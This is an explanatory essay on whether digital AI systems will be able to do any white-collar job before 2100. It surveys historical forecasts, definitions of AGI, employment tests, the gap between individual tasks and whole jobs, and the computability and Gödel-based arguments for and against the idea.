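# Whether digital computers can do any white-collar job, and whether they will before 2100

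## The prediction and the argument around it

The prediction is that before 2100, a single kind of AI system running on digital computers will be able to do any white-collar job at least as well as a competent human professional. Such a system would be artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the sense that matters for employment. A white-collar job is one that is mainly non-physical and done largely through documents, speech and a computer, such as accountancy, contract law or software engineering.

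That sentence combines a level of ability, a kind of machine and a date, and the prediction is false if any one of them is wrong. The machine must be able to do *any* white-collar job, so a system that could replace accountants but could not edit a newspaper would fall short, though how strictly to read "any" is a separate question. It must be a digital computer, so an analogue device modelled on brain tissue would not count even if it reached the same level. It must also exist before 2100, so a system that arrived in 2130 would be too late. The prediction concerns only what machines will be *able* to do, not whether firms will buy them or the law will let them sign an audit.

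### Simon and Minsky

The idea is as old as the field of artificial intelligence. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that the machine they had in mind was a digital computer.

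The conjecture had no date. Herbert Simon, an economist and another of the field's founders, set a deadline when he predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this prediction to 1965, as RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does. Muehlhauser tracked down the originals of many early forecasts and, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), dates it to 1960, the year of Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision*. Either way, the deadline had passed by 1985.

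In context, Simon separated what machines could technically do from what it would be economical to have them do, and he expected the division of labour to follow comparative advantage. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) illustrates the principle with two office workers. One is better than the other at both management and secretarial work, but her lead in management is larger, so it can still be economical to leave all the secretarial work to her colleague. By the same reasoning, Simon expected people to keep some open-ended problem solving, some face-to-face service and work in rough physical surroundings, even once machines could do everything. Because of this passage, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines with fully human-level ability. Langlois thinks that Simon's 1960 predictions about the organisation of work have held up remarkably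 well. But Simon still made the technological claim, and it was wrong.

Minsky was vaguer about the date. He wrote in *Computation* (1967) that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Most were still outside it a generation later. RealClearHistory suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing. It also recalls that in 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a skeptic, observed that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Later programs far surpassed that level.

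The question is under debate in late 2026 because heads of AI laboratories have given dates only years away, one of them "as early as 2026", according to *What Will Remain for People to Do?*, an essay on the future of work. The essay finds good reasons to discount such claims, but it also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that investment in the technology has reached ten times the budget of the Manhattan Project. With 2026 nearly over, people can now check the earliest of those dates against what existing machines can do.

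### The machines in question

A digital computer is a machine that manipulates discrete symbols, in practice ones and zeros, by fixed rules. Its theoretical model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. A real computer is equivalent to a Turing machine with limited memory. Given the right program, one such machine can imitate any other. Shannon put the point broadly in a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, saying that computers can do anything that someone can describe in detail with a finite set of instructions. There are also other kinds of computers, such as analogue devices, which use continuous quantities like voltages. For that reason, the University of Liverpool's *Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of AI* says we need a reasonably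 clear notion of "computer" before we argue about what computers can do.

For decades engineers programmed computers by working out the steps of a task and writing them down. The classical AI systems that dominated until the early 2000s consisted of formal rules that human experts coded by hand, as The New Atlantis explains in *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, its review of a sceptical book by the computer scientist Erik Larson. These systems could prove theorems but did poorly at most other things.

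Training works differently. The engineer writes a program that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, supplies examples, and lets an automatic procedure change the numbers until the outputs improve. The program is nowadays usually a neural network, a web of simple units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by its own adjustable weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

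y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is another adjustable number, and the output y becomes an input to units in the next layer. Suppose the network is to label photographs. The weights are random at first, so the first labels are useless. For each photograph, the training procedure measures how far the output is from the correct label, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many such corrections, the network can label photographs it was not trained on, even though nobody has written a rule for recognising, say, a cup.

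The trained network still runs on a digital computer and follows fixed rules at every step, but they are rules of arithmetic, and none of them is about cups. The old complaint that computers "only follow rules" was partly a complaint about hand-coded rules. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the 1960s.

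A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

That further training often includes reinforcement learning, which does not need correct answers to copy. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared this to a Skinner box, in which a psychologist rewards an animal with food for pressing a lever at the right signal. He added that the rewards tend to be "wimpy", according to Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, a digest of a 2018 interview.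 A text predictor gets a correction at every word, but a system trained by reinforcement to draft a whole contract may get a single score at the end, which does little to show which of its hundreds of choices were good.

A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, could not write a letter. A general system can do many kinds of work, including kinds that nobody prepared it for. Large language models fall somewhere between the two, since one model can draft a letter, repair a program and summarise a court judgment.

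Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, denies that such breadth amounts to generality. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, not a large set of slowly acquired skills. The prediction, however, is about which jobs a system can do, regardless of how it acquired the skills. A large enough set of slowly acquired skills might fulfil it, unless the jobs require learning new things quickly, as many do.

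### The case against

The strong sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any white-collar job requires conceptual understanding.
2. Digital computers cannot produce conceptual understanding.
3. Therefore digital computers will never be able to do every white-collar job.

Someone has conceptual understanding when they grasp a concept well enough to apply it to new cases, draw inferences from it and explain it. For example, an accountant who understands depreciation can decide how to treat an asset that no manual mentions, and can explain the decision to the client.

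Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The argument assumes more than it needs. Because the prediction covers every white-collar job, a single job that requires conceptual understanding would be enough to refute it, so the sceptic could concede that some clerical work requires none. But "understanding" has to mean the same thing in both premises. The conclusion does not follow if the word means an ability to use a concept in the premise about jobs and a conscious experience of grasping it in the premise about computers.

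*Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* defends the claim of impossibility with two ideas from Dreyfus. The first is that human knowledge is partly tacit, so people cannot articulate all of it and put it into a program. The second is that computers "are not in the world", meaning that they have no part in the life from which people get their concepts. The first idea is a much stronger objection to hand-coded programs than to trained networks, because training does not require anyone to articulate the knowledge. The second applies to both, because it does not depend on how engineers give a machine its abilities.

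Many sceptics make a milder case:

1. White-collar work requires conceptual understanding.
2. Nobody knows how to make a digital computer produce it.
3. Success at games and other narrow tasks shows no progress towards it.
4. Therefore a system able to do any white-collar job is unlikely to arrive before 2100.

Larson takes a similar position in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The New Atlantis reports that he calls human-level AI a "scientific unknown" that needs fundamental breakthroughs. He argues that the missing ability is abduction, in which people form a hypothesis that would explain puzzling facts. Deduction, by contrast, applies rules, and induction finds regularities in data. Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin uses abduction when he concludes from a razor, tufts of hair and a strange voice that the murderer was an orangutan. According to Larson, nobody knows how to turn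 this kind of inference into instructions or a statistical model, and games do not help because, unlike the real world, they have fixed rules and a set objective.

The reviewer adds the example of a coffee mug. Its owner knows that it could hold a few batteries and that it took no part in the French Revolution, probably without ever having thought about either. When a draught blows through the window, the only fact about the mug that matters is that it can hold down paper. On this account, common sense is largely the ability to pick out the relevant fact and ignore the rest.

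Larson published about a year after the language model GPT-3 came out, so his account of the state of the art is out of date, but his point about abduction does not depend on it. The milder argument also has a gap, because getting from "nobody knows how" to "unlikely before 2100" requires some estimate of how fast people discover such things, and the premises don't include one.

Not knowing how the brain performs a task is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. In 1961 Shannon thought the more serious difficulty in imitating a brain was that someone would first have to describe the brain, or the desired operation, exactly. Engineers can now train a network without describing the skill they want, if they have examples of it or a way to score attempts. Whether such training can produce understanding is disputed, but engineers' inability to explain how understanding works does not settle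 the dispute.

Scepticism about the next few years is another distinct position. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than one in a thousand, but a reader could accept that estimate and still expect AGI by 2070.

### The case for

People who expect the prediction to come true can argue as follows:

1. Human brains do white-collar work, and they do it by physical processes.
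2. A digital computer can match what those processes achieve.
3. The ability of AI systems has been spreading from narrow tasks to many.
4. More than seventy years remain before 2100.
5. Therefore a digital AI system able to do any white-collar job will probably arrive before 2100.

The premises about brains and computers are meant to show that such a system is possible. A reader's comment on *Could Robots Take All Our Jobs?*, a philosophical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the brain is a physical system, then every argument that physical systems cannot do what it does must be wrong. The commenter also recognizes that a machine that does what the brain does might have to be something other than a digital computer. A person can therefore believe the mind is entirely physical and still reject the prediction, by holding that the brain relies on some process that no step-by-step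 procedure can reproduce.

Rapaport defends the premise about digital computers indirectly. He treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, meaning that a step-by-step procedure can work it out. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Such proofs exist for other problems. The best known, about the halting problem, shows that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mathematicians generally accept that proof, but no comparable argument about cognition has won the same acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI will fail, and he distinguishes this from the claim that it will succeed. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has proved cognition computable either.

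A computer that can do a job in principle may still be too slow to do it in practice, for example if it takes a year to answer an email. Shannon granted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could imitate it exactly, but he warned that a machine imitating another is generally much slower than the original.

The 2100 date rests on how AI's abilities have spread across tasks and on how much time remains. The seventy years left help the prediction only if progress continues at a reasonable rate. Optimists see each generation of systems taking on a wider range of tasks, but Larson sees systems finding patterns in a series of closed domains, and he draws no conclusions from this about the open-ended situations in which people work.

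## What it means to be able to do any white-collar job

Calling a machine "general" means little without specifying the range of tasks, the standard of performance and the resources available. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the same point.

This prediction covers every white-collar job. The system must do each job as well as a competent professional, roughly the middle of those who already do it for a living, so it need not beat the best tax lawyer in the country. It can cost any amount, but it must finish the work in time to be useful. One kind of system must cover all the occupations, though separate copies may learn separate jobs, as people with the same schooling do. A collection of unrelated programs, each built for one occupation, would not count.

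"Any" is the strictest word in the prediction, because a single exception would make it false. Most other definitions of AGI use "most" or "almost all" instead.

### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of testing machines by employment comes from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI. In a 2005 paper, quoted at length in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, with an "employment test" that AI programs would pass by doing the jobs people ordinarily do. Only about half of his 22 sample jobs were office work, such as financial examiner, paralegal and marriage counsellor. The others included dishwasher and roofer's helper. The test also measures progress, as the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and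 he answered that humans do all of those jobs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs and later required only that we be able to automate them. One reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip manufacturing did.

MIRI suggests making the test concrete by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass every exam. But many unusually skilled people could pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training for it, and a machine with general intelligence should train much faster.

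Exams are a poor test of whether a machine can do a job, though. Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that tests for humans assume the candidate has the basic features of human intelligence. A machine might pass a bookkeeping exam but be unable to remember on Thursday what a client said on Monday, which the exam doesn't check because any human candidate can do it.

### Other definitions of AGI

In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) writes that he introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" to researchers as the title of a 2005 book, and later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. He adds that the term has several related meanings but still no generally accepted definition.

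The research group AI Impacts uses two definitions in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point at which machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave most of its respondents a less demanding definition, under which machines need only "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A collection of narrow systems would meet this definition.

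OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and whether a system meets the definition would depend on which is used. The company now puts less emphasis on the term, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a report on new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

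*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale runs from "Emerging", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, to "Superhuman". The level closest to the prediction is "Competent AGI", which performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The percentile covers only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's translations are compared with those of translators. The paper rated the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging" because they were competent at short essays and simple coding but below that level at most other tasks.

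Their scale has many steps for quality but only two for breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such criteria, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for this. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose graded levels of generality, the highest of which covers the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on psychology to define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0% to 100% on the separate abilities that make up human cognition. This differs from the job criterion because a well-educated adult needs years of further training to draft a merger agreement. A system could therefore score 100% and still have to learn the job.

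The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the standard closest to the prediction. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

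| Standard | "Any" or "most" | Quality | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction | Any white-collar job | At least as good as a competent professional | No limit | Excluded |
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs people ordinarily do, scored by the fraction achieved | Acceptable performance | No limit | Included |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Not excluded |
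| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included |
| 2019 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid human | No limit | Included |
| OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not stated | Unclear |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Not stated | Not required |
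| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at least 90% of its tasks | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | At most five times human labour | Excluded |

The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is the closest to the prediction, but a system could meet it without being able to do every white-collar job, or the reverse. Suppose a system beats nine out of ten accountants at 90% of their tasks but cannot handle a dispute with the tax office. If it did as well in other occupations, it would meet the standard, even though it could not do an accountant's whole job. A system that was only as good as an ordinary accountant at every task could do the whole job but would not meet the standard. Forecasts about the standard are therefore only a rough guide to whether computers will be able to do every white-collar job.

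Small words also make other definitions unclear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", and a reader of its blog complained that nobody had specified "virtually". FutureSearch, which compares individual forecasters, uses "most purely cognitive labor" and admits that even this shared definition is a bit of a stretch for some of the forecasters.

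### Ability, cost and permission

A system becoming able to do a job is different from it becoming cheaper than a person, or from employers and the law letting it take over, though people often confuse the three. Suppose a system can prepare a small company's annual accounts as well as a competent accountant, but each set costs $2,000 in computing, against $800 in accountant's fees. Almost nobody would pay for it. Even if the computing cost later falls to $50, the accountant keeps the client as long as the company's bank insists on a qualified accountant's signature. For this piece of work, the system already met the prediction's standard when it cost $2,000.

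Morris and colleagues recommend defining AGI by potential rather than deployment, because deployment depends on legal, social and ethical questions as well as technical ones. They find economic definitions such as OpenAI's awkward because a system must be deployed before it produces economic value. Grace and colleagues similarly told their respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", though their definitions still require the machine to be cheaper. AI Impacts (2014) had earlier distinguished human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost. The second is more relevant to concerns about unemployment.

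The three events need not come in that order. A firm can replace its help desk with a cheap system that does the work worse, so lay-offs don't prove that a system can do the job. The reader who complained about "virtually" also thought lay-offs were a terrible measure because of labour laws, and suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. That comparison would better measure how much the company values the systems, but it would not show that they can do a whole job.

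### Why tasks do not add up to a job

A job is a changing bundle of tasks plus responsibility for how they fit together. The survey respondents' dates for full automation of labour were consistently more than sixty years later than their dates for HLMI, so they apparently did not expect machines that can do every task to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and do not know its cause. It may come from the wording, or from asking people to think through particular occupations first. Some respondents may have included physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have imagined adoption despite the instruction. The gap is therefore weak evidence that jobs are harder to automate than tasks, but there are better reasons to think so.

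One of them is arithmetic. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a system does each step correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance that the whole job comes out right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. To get the whole job right 95% of the time, the system would need to do each step correctly about 99.7% of the time. An impressive score on single tasks can go with a poor record on whole jobs.

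Catching errors makes a large difference. If the system notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate at each step rises from 95% to 99%, and the chance of a correct result rises to about 82%. Errors compound for human professionals too, and they get by because they reread their work, notice when a total looks odd and ask colleagues. The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of unusually awkward cases, the other 95% would come out right. The average score on individual steps is therefore not enough to show how well a system does a whole job.

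Another reason is that somebody has to decide what the tasks are. A test usually supplies the question, but an office manager has to notice that a supplier has stopped replying and work out whether it matters. Morris and colleagues treat learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for clarification or help as prerequisites for generality. Wiblin (2026) calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He describes experiments that try to measure this gap, including a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

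A list of human tasks can also make a job look harder for a machine than it is. Davis observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A system that reads every invoice as it arrives does not need to search a filing cabinet for old ones, even if the clerk it replaces spends an hour a day doing so. A fair comparison looks at the machine's results and the person's, over a period long enough for mistakes to be found.

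### A judge, a notary, a therapist and a manager

Some jobs seem to require a human whatever machines can do, and the surveys make an exception for this. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, "e.g. being accepted as a jury member", and *Forecasting AI Progress* set aside tasks that are "legally or culturally restricted to humans". The prediction needs a similar exception, or a law reserving one profession for humans could refute it. But if the exception is too broad, defenders of the prediction could excuse any failure by saying that the job required a human. To test such an excuse, we can imagine a qualified person signing the machine's work without changing it. The obstacle is the machine's status if the work would then be good enough, and its ability otherwise.

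A notary's job is the clearest example of one that depends on legal status as well as skill. A machine would need the skill to check identities and papers and to notice when someone is signing under pressure. But much of a notarised document's value comes from the state having authorised a particular person to certify it.

A judge's authority, too, comes from appointment, but it is also uncertain whether a computer has the ability to do the job. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* says that law professors have found language models deciding cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter thinks this is because the models learn from written opinions and never see the unwritten grounds that often decide cases in appeal courts. This is a blog comment with no study attached, but the failure it describes would remain even if a human signed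 the model's decisions. It is also debatable whether judges *should* decide on unwritten grounds. If they shouldn't, a model that decides cases differently from human judges might still be as good at the job.

Therapy is harder to classify. Nilsson put marriage and family counsellors on his list, so he evidently thought machines should be able to do counselling. Suppose that clients of a text-based service improve as much with a machine as with a human therapist when they don't know which they have, but that the benefit disappears when they find out. The machine can then do everything except be a person, and the obstacle is its status. If clients improve less even when they don't know, the machine lacks ability. Some therapists would reply that a person's care is itself the treatment. If so, being human is an intrinsic advantage in a large part of the job, and the exemption removes much of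 what the test was supposed to measure.

A manager who has spent ten years at one firm knows which customers pay late, which two department heads cannot share a project and why the last reorganisation failed. Most of this is not written down, so a machine cannot acquire it from general training and has to learn it on the job. A competent manager hired from outside would not know these things either, so the fair test is whether the system, given the same years and the same access to people, would end up as useful as she is. She has no special legal status, so the obstacle to a machine doing her job is one of ability, which no change in the law would remove.

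### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that, by reasonable standards, current large language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Chen and his colleagues want us to judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do.

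In an account for the University of California, Johnson describes an argument that sorts evidence of general intelligence into three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. According to this argument, leading models have reached the first two levels, and nobody should demand the third. General intelligence, on this view, also doesn't require perfection, a body or mastery of every field, since no individual human has mastered every field.

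In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that later generations would recognise the models of that time as the first true AGIs, just as people now recognise the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow. Morris and colleagues answered that an AGI must perform well as well as be general, so a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet qualify.

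Philosophers who replied to the *Nature* piece on Daily Nous mostly attacked its definition. Daniel Story noted that the piece measures intelligence by what humans can do, yet calls it "anthropocentric bias" when critics insist on a body. The piece argues that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent. Story replied that such an alien might well be intelligent but would not meet the piece's own definition, because it would lack motor control, which he counts among the core human abilities. Tim Maudlin objected that a huge look-up table could produce the same answers with no intelligence at all. Martin Peterson, however, found the article "pretty good and convincing".

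Other replies are more relevant to employment. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. The *Nature* article had already argued that intelligence does not require autonomy, giving the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which only has to answer questions accurately. That may be right about intelligence, but an oracle would do an office manager's job poorly, because much of the work is noticing things nobody has asked about. Another commenter observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers are likely to be wrong, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. Unpredictable errors are harder to catch in a job of 20 steps.

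The *Nature* paper also says that slow learning does not count against intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to master the game is as good as one who took a single year. This seems correct for chess, but learning speed matters in a job, because the manager's firm cannot give a newcomer thousands of years of its own history to learn from.

So the *Nature* piece could be right even if the prediction is unfulfilled, because its standard is the general competence of one person, while the prediction requires the competence of the whole white-collar workforce, occupation by occupation. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further, arguing that humans are not general intelligences, so "human-level" and "general" mean different things. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* piece, objects to its slip from "general intelligence" to AGI, and concludes that the question itself is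 the bigger problem.

### The objection that AGI is too vague

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, would agree that the question is badly posed. They describe several traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People use the same word and assume they share a goal when they don't. Vague concepts lead to flawed experiments and claims that nobody can refute. Researchers present choices about what society should value as if they were purely technical, and they use the supposed generality of a tool to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to OpenAI's economic definition, which they say reduces complex social and scientific questions to a single economic measure. They want research to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI.

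One common reply is that useful work can proceed without exact definitions. MIRI made this point about the concept of number, and Goertzel compares AGI with "life", which biologists cannot define precisely although they study viruses and build synthetic organisms. This is a good defence of a research field, but it helps less with forecasting, because two people who disagree about what AGI is cannot settle a bet on when it will arrive.

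Much of the objection doesn't apply to the job criterion, because people can check whether a system meets it. A sceptic can refute a claim of success by pointing to an occupation in which the system does worse than an ordinary professional. To make the criterion fully testable, people would still have to fix the list of occupations and the year it describes, since jobs change and the machines will change them. The parties would also have to agree on who judges the work and how long each trial lasts. A month might be enough to test a system as a proofreader, but testing it as a manager would take years.

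The criterion is still open to the complaint about values. It leaves out uses of intelligence other than paid office work, such as raising a child or writing a poem that nobody will buy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reasonably object to making it the goal of a whole science. But the omission does little harm in a forecast about employment, which has a narrower purpose.

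## Whether a digital computer could do it in principle

A digital system can pass the job test only if a computer can do the work in principle, and several writers claim to have proved that it can't. Some of them accept that the brain is physical but disagree with the optimists about what follows from that.

### From brains to computers

The usual argument that a digital computer could in principle do any white-collar job starts from the Church-Turing thesis, which the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing arrived at independently in 1936. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure, such as long division, with unlimited time and paper. The thesis covers only procedures of this kind, though people often quote it as if it covered everything a brain does. A judge deciding whether to believe a witness may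 not be following a mechanical procedure, and if she isn't, the thesis doesn't apply to her.

To get to brains, the argument needs a claim about physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed one in 1985: a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the argument that their opponents build on it, which goes roughly like this:

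1. The human brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. A universal computer can simulate any such system to any accuracy.
4. Therefore nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

In quantum mechanics, the law for a closed system takes the form

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H (the Hamiltonian) describes the system's energy, t is time, ħ is a constant of nature, and U(t) turns the system's starting state into its state at time t. Anyone who has H and the starting state can, in principle, calculate the system's state at any later time.

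The premise about finite realisability rules out a soul, and also a brain whose thinking depends on infinitely precise quantities. The premise about laws assumes that living tissue obeys the same physics as everything else. Deutsch's principle is a widely accepted but unproven conjecture about physics. Deutsch found that ordinary Turing machines cannot satisfy it for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer as a machine that can.

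The difference between quantum and digital computers matters here because the prediction is about digital ones. But a digital computer can calculate what a quantum computer would do, to any desired accuracy, although the known general methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. If thinking relied on large-scale quantum effects, a digital computer could therefore still imitate it in principle, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful. Few neuroscientists believe thinking relies on such effects.

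Landgrebe and Smith make the more practical objection that the simulation would require H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has this information or any way to measure it, which rules out making an accountant by copying one atom by atom. But the argument from physics was only meant to show that a brain's abilities are computable, and Landgrebe and Smith, who call themselves strict materialists, accept that a brain might be simulable in principle even if nobody can ever obtain the model.

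An employer doesn't need the copy anyway. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two ways of imitating a person. A machine *simulates* a person's behaviour if it gets the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever method. It *emulates* the behaviour if it also follows the same procedure, perhaps down to the way it stores the information. Two clerks can alphabetize a drawer of files by different methods and get the same result. Likewise, someone who pays for a tax return needs a correct return, whether or not nerve cells produced it. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on this point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." There is also no standard brain to copy, because competent accountants differ from one another, so a machine only has to perform within their range.

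So the work requires only a program whose outputs are good enough. Mathematicians have given a further reason to think that such programs exist. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function f over a bounded range of inputs. For any error ε above zero, however small, there is a network g for which

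|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the range

If drafting an audit report is a function from a client's documents to a text, and if that function meets the theorem's conditions, some network can approximate it to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this settles little, because training may never find that network. They add that the theorem covers only fixed functions over bounded inputs, but the world keeps changing, so there may be no stable function to approximate. They concede that the capacity of networks to represent things "is not the bottleneck".

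### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The philosopher John Lucas claimed in 1961 that a theorem of logic shows what computers cannot do, whereas John Searle's and Hubert Dreyfus's objections concern understanding. The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, is about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from them, all exact enough for a machine to check each step. It is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict G, so the system would be inconsistent.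 A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which is what G states, so G is true. Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own.

Lucas and Penrose reason from this as follows:

1. A computer that produces mathematical truths is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove its own G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
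4. Therefore no computer can match the mathematician.

Penrose also concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he suggested that a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity would describe it. If he is right, Deutsch's principle is false.

Most logicians reject the argument, usually because they dispute its claim about what the mathematician can see. Gödel proved that G is true if the system is consistent, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam observed in 1960 that a machine can prove this too. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. She may well know this about a small, familiar system. But the system in this argument is equivalent to her entire mathematical ability, so she would have to know that she never contradicts herself. Mathematicians can be wrong about consistency even in systems they designed.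 Gottlob Frege believed he had given arithmetic secure logical foundations until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from his axioms.

Penrose's 1994 book has a version meant to avoid this. The mathematician supposes that she is a particular formal system and reasons from her confidence that she is sound, meaning that she never accepts a falsehood. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that assuming we know we are sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not minds are computers, so we may be sound but cannot know it. The logician Solomon Feferman, reviewing the same book, found errors in its handling of the logic and doubted that a mathematician's trial and error much resembles deduction in a formal system.

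The premise that a computer is equivalent to a consistent formal system is also questionable. A program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them still runs on a digital computer, and Gödel's theorem does not limit which statements it may eventually label as true. Turing made much the same point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

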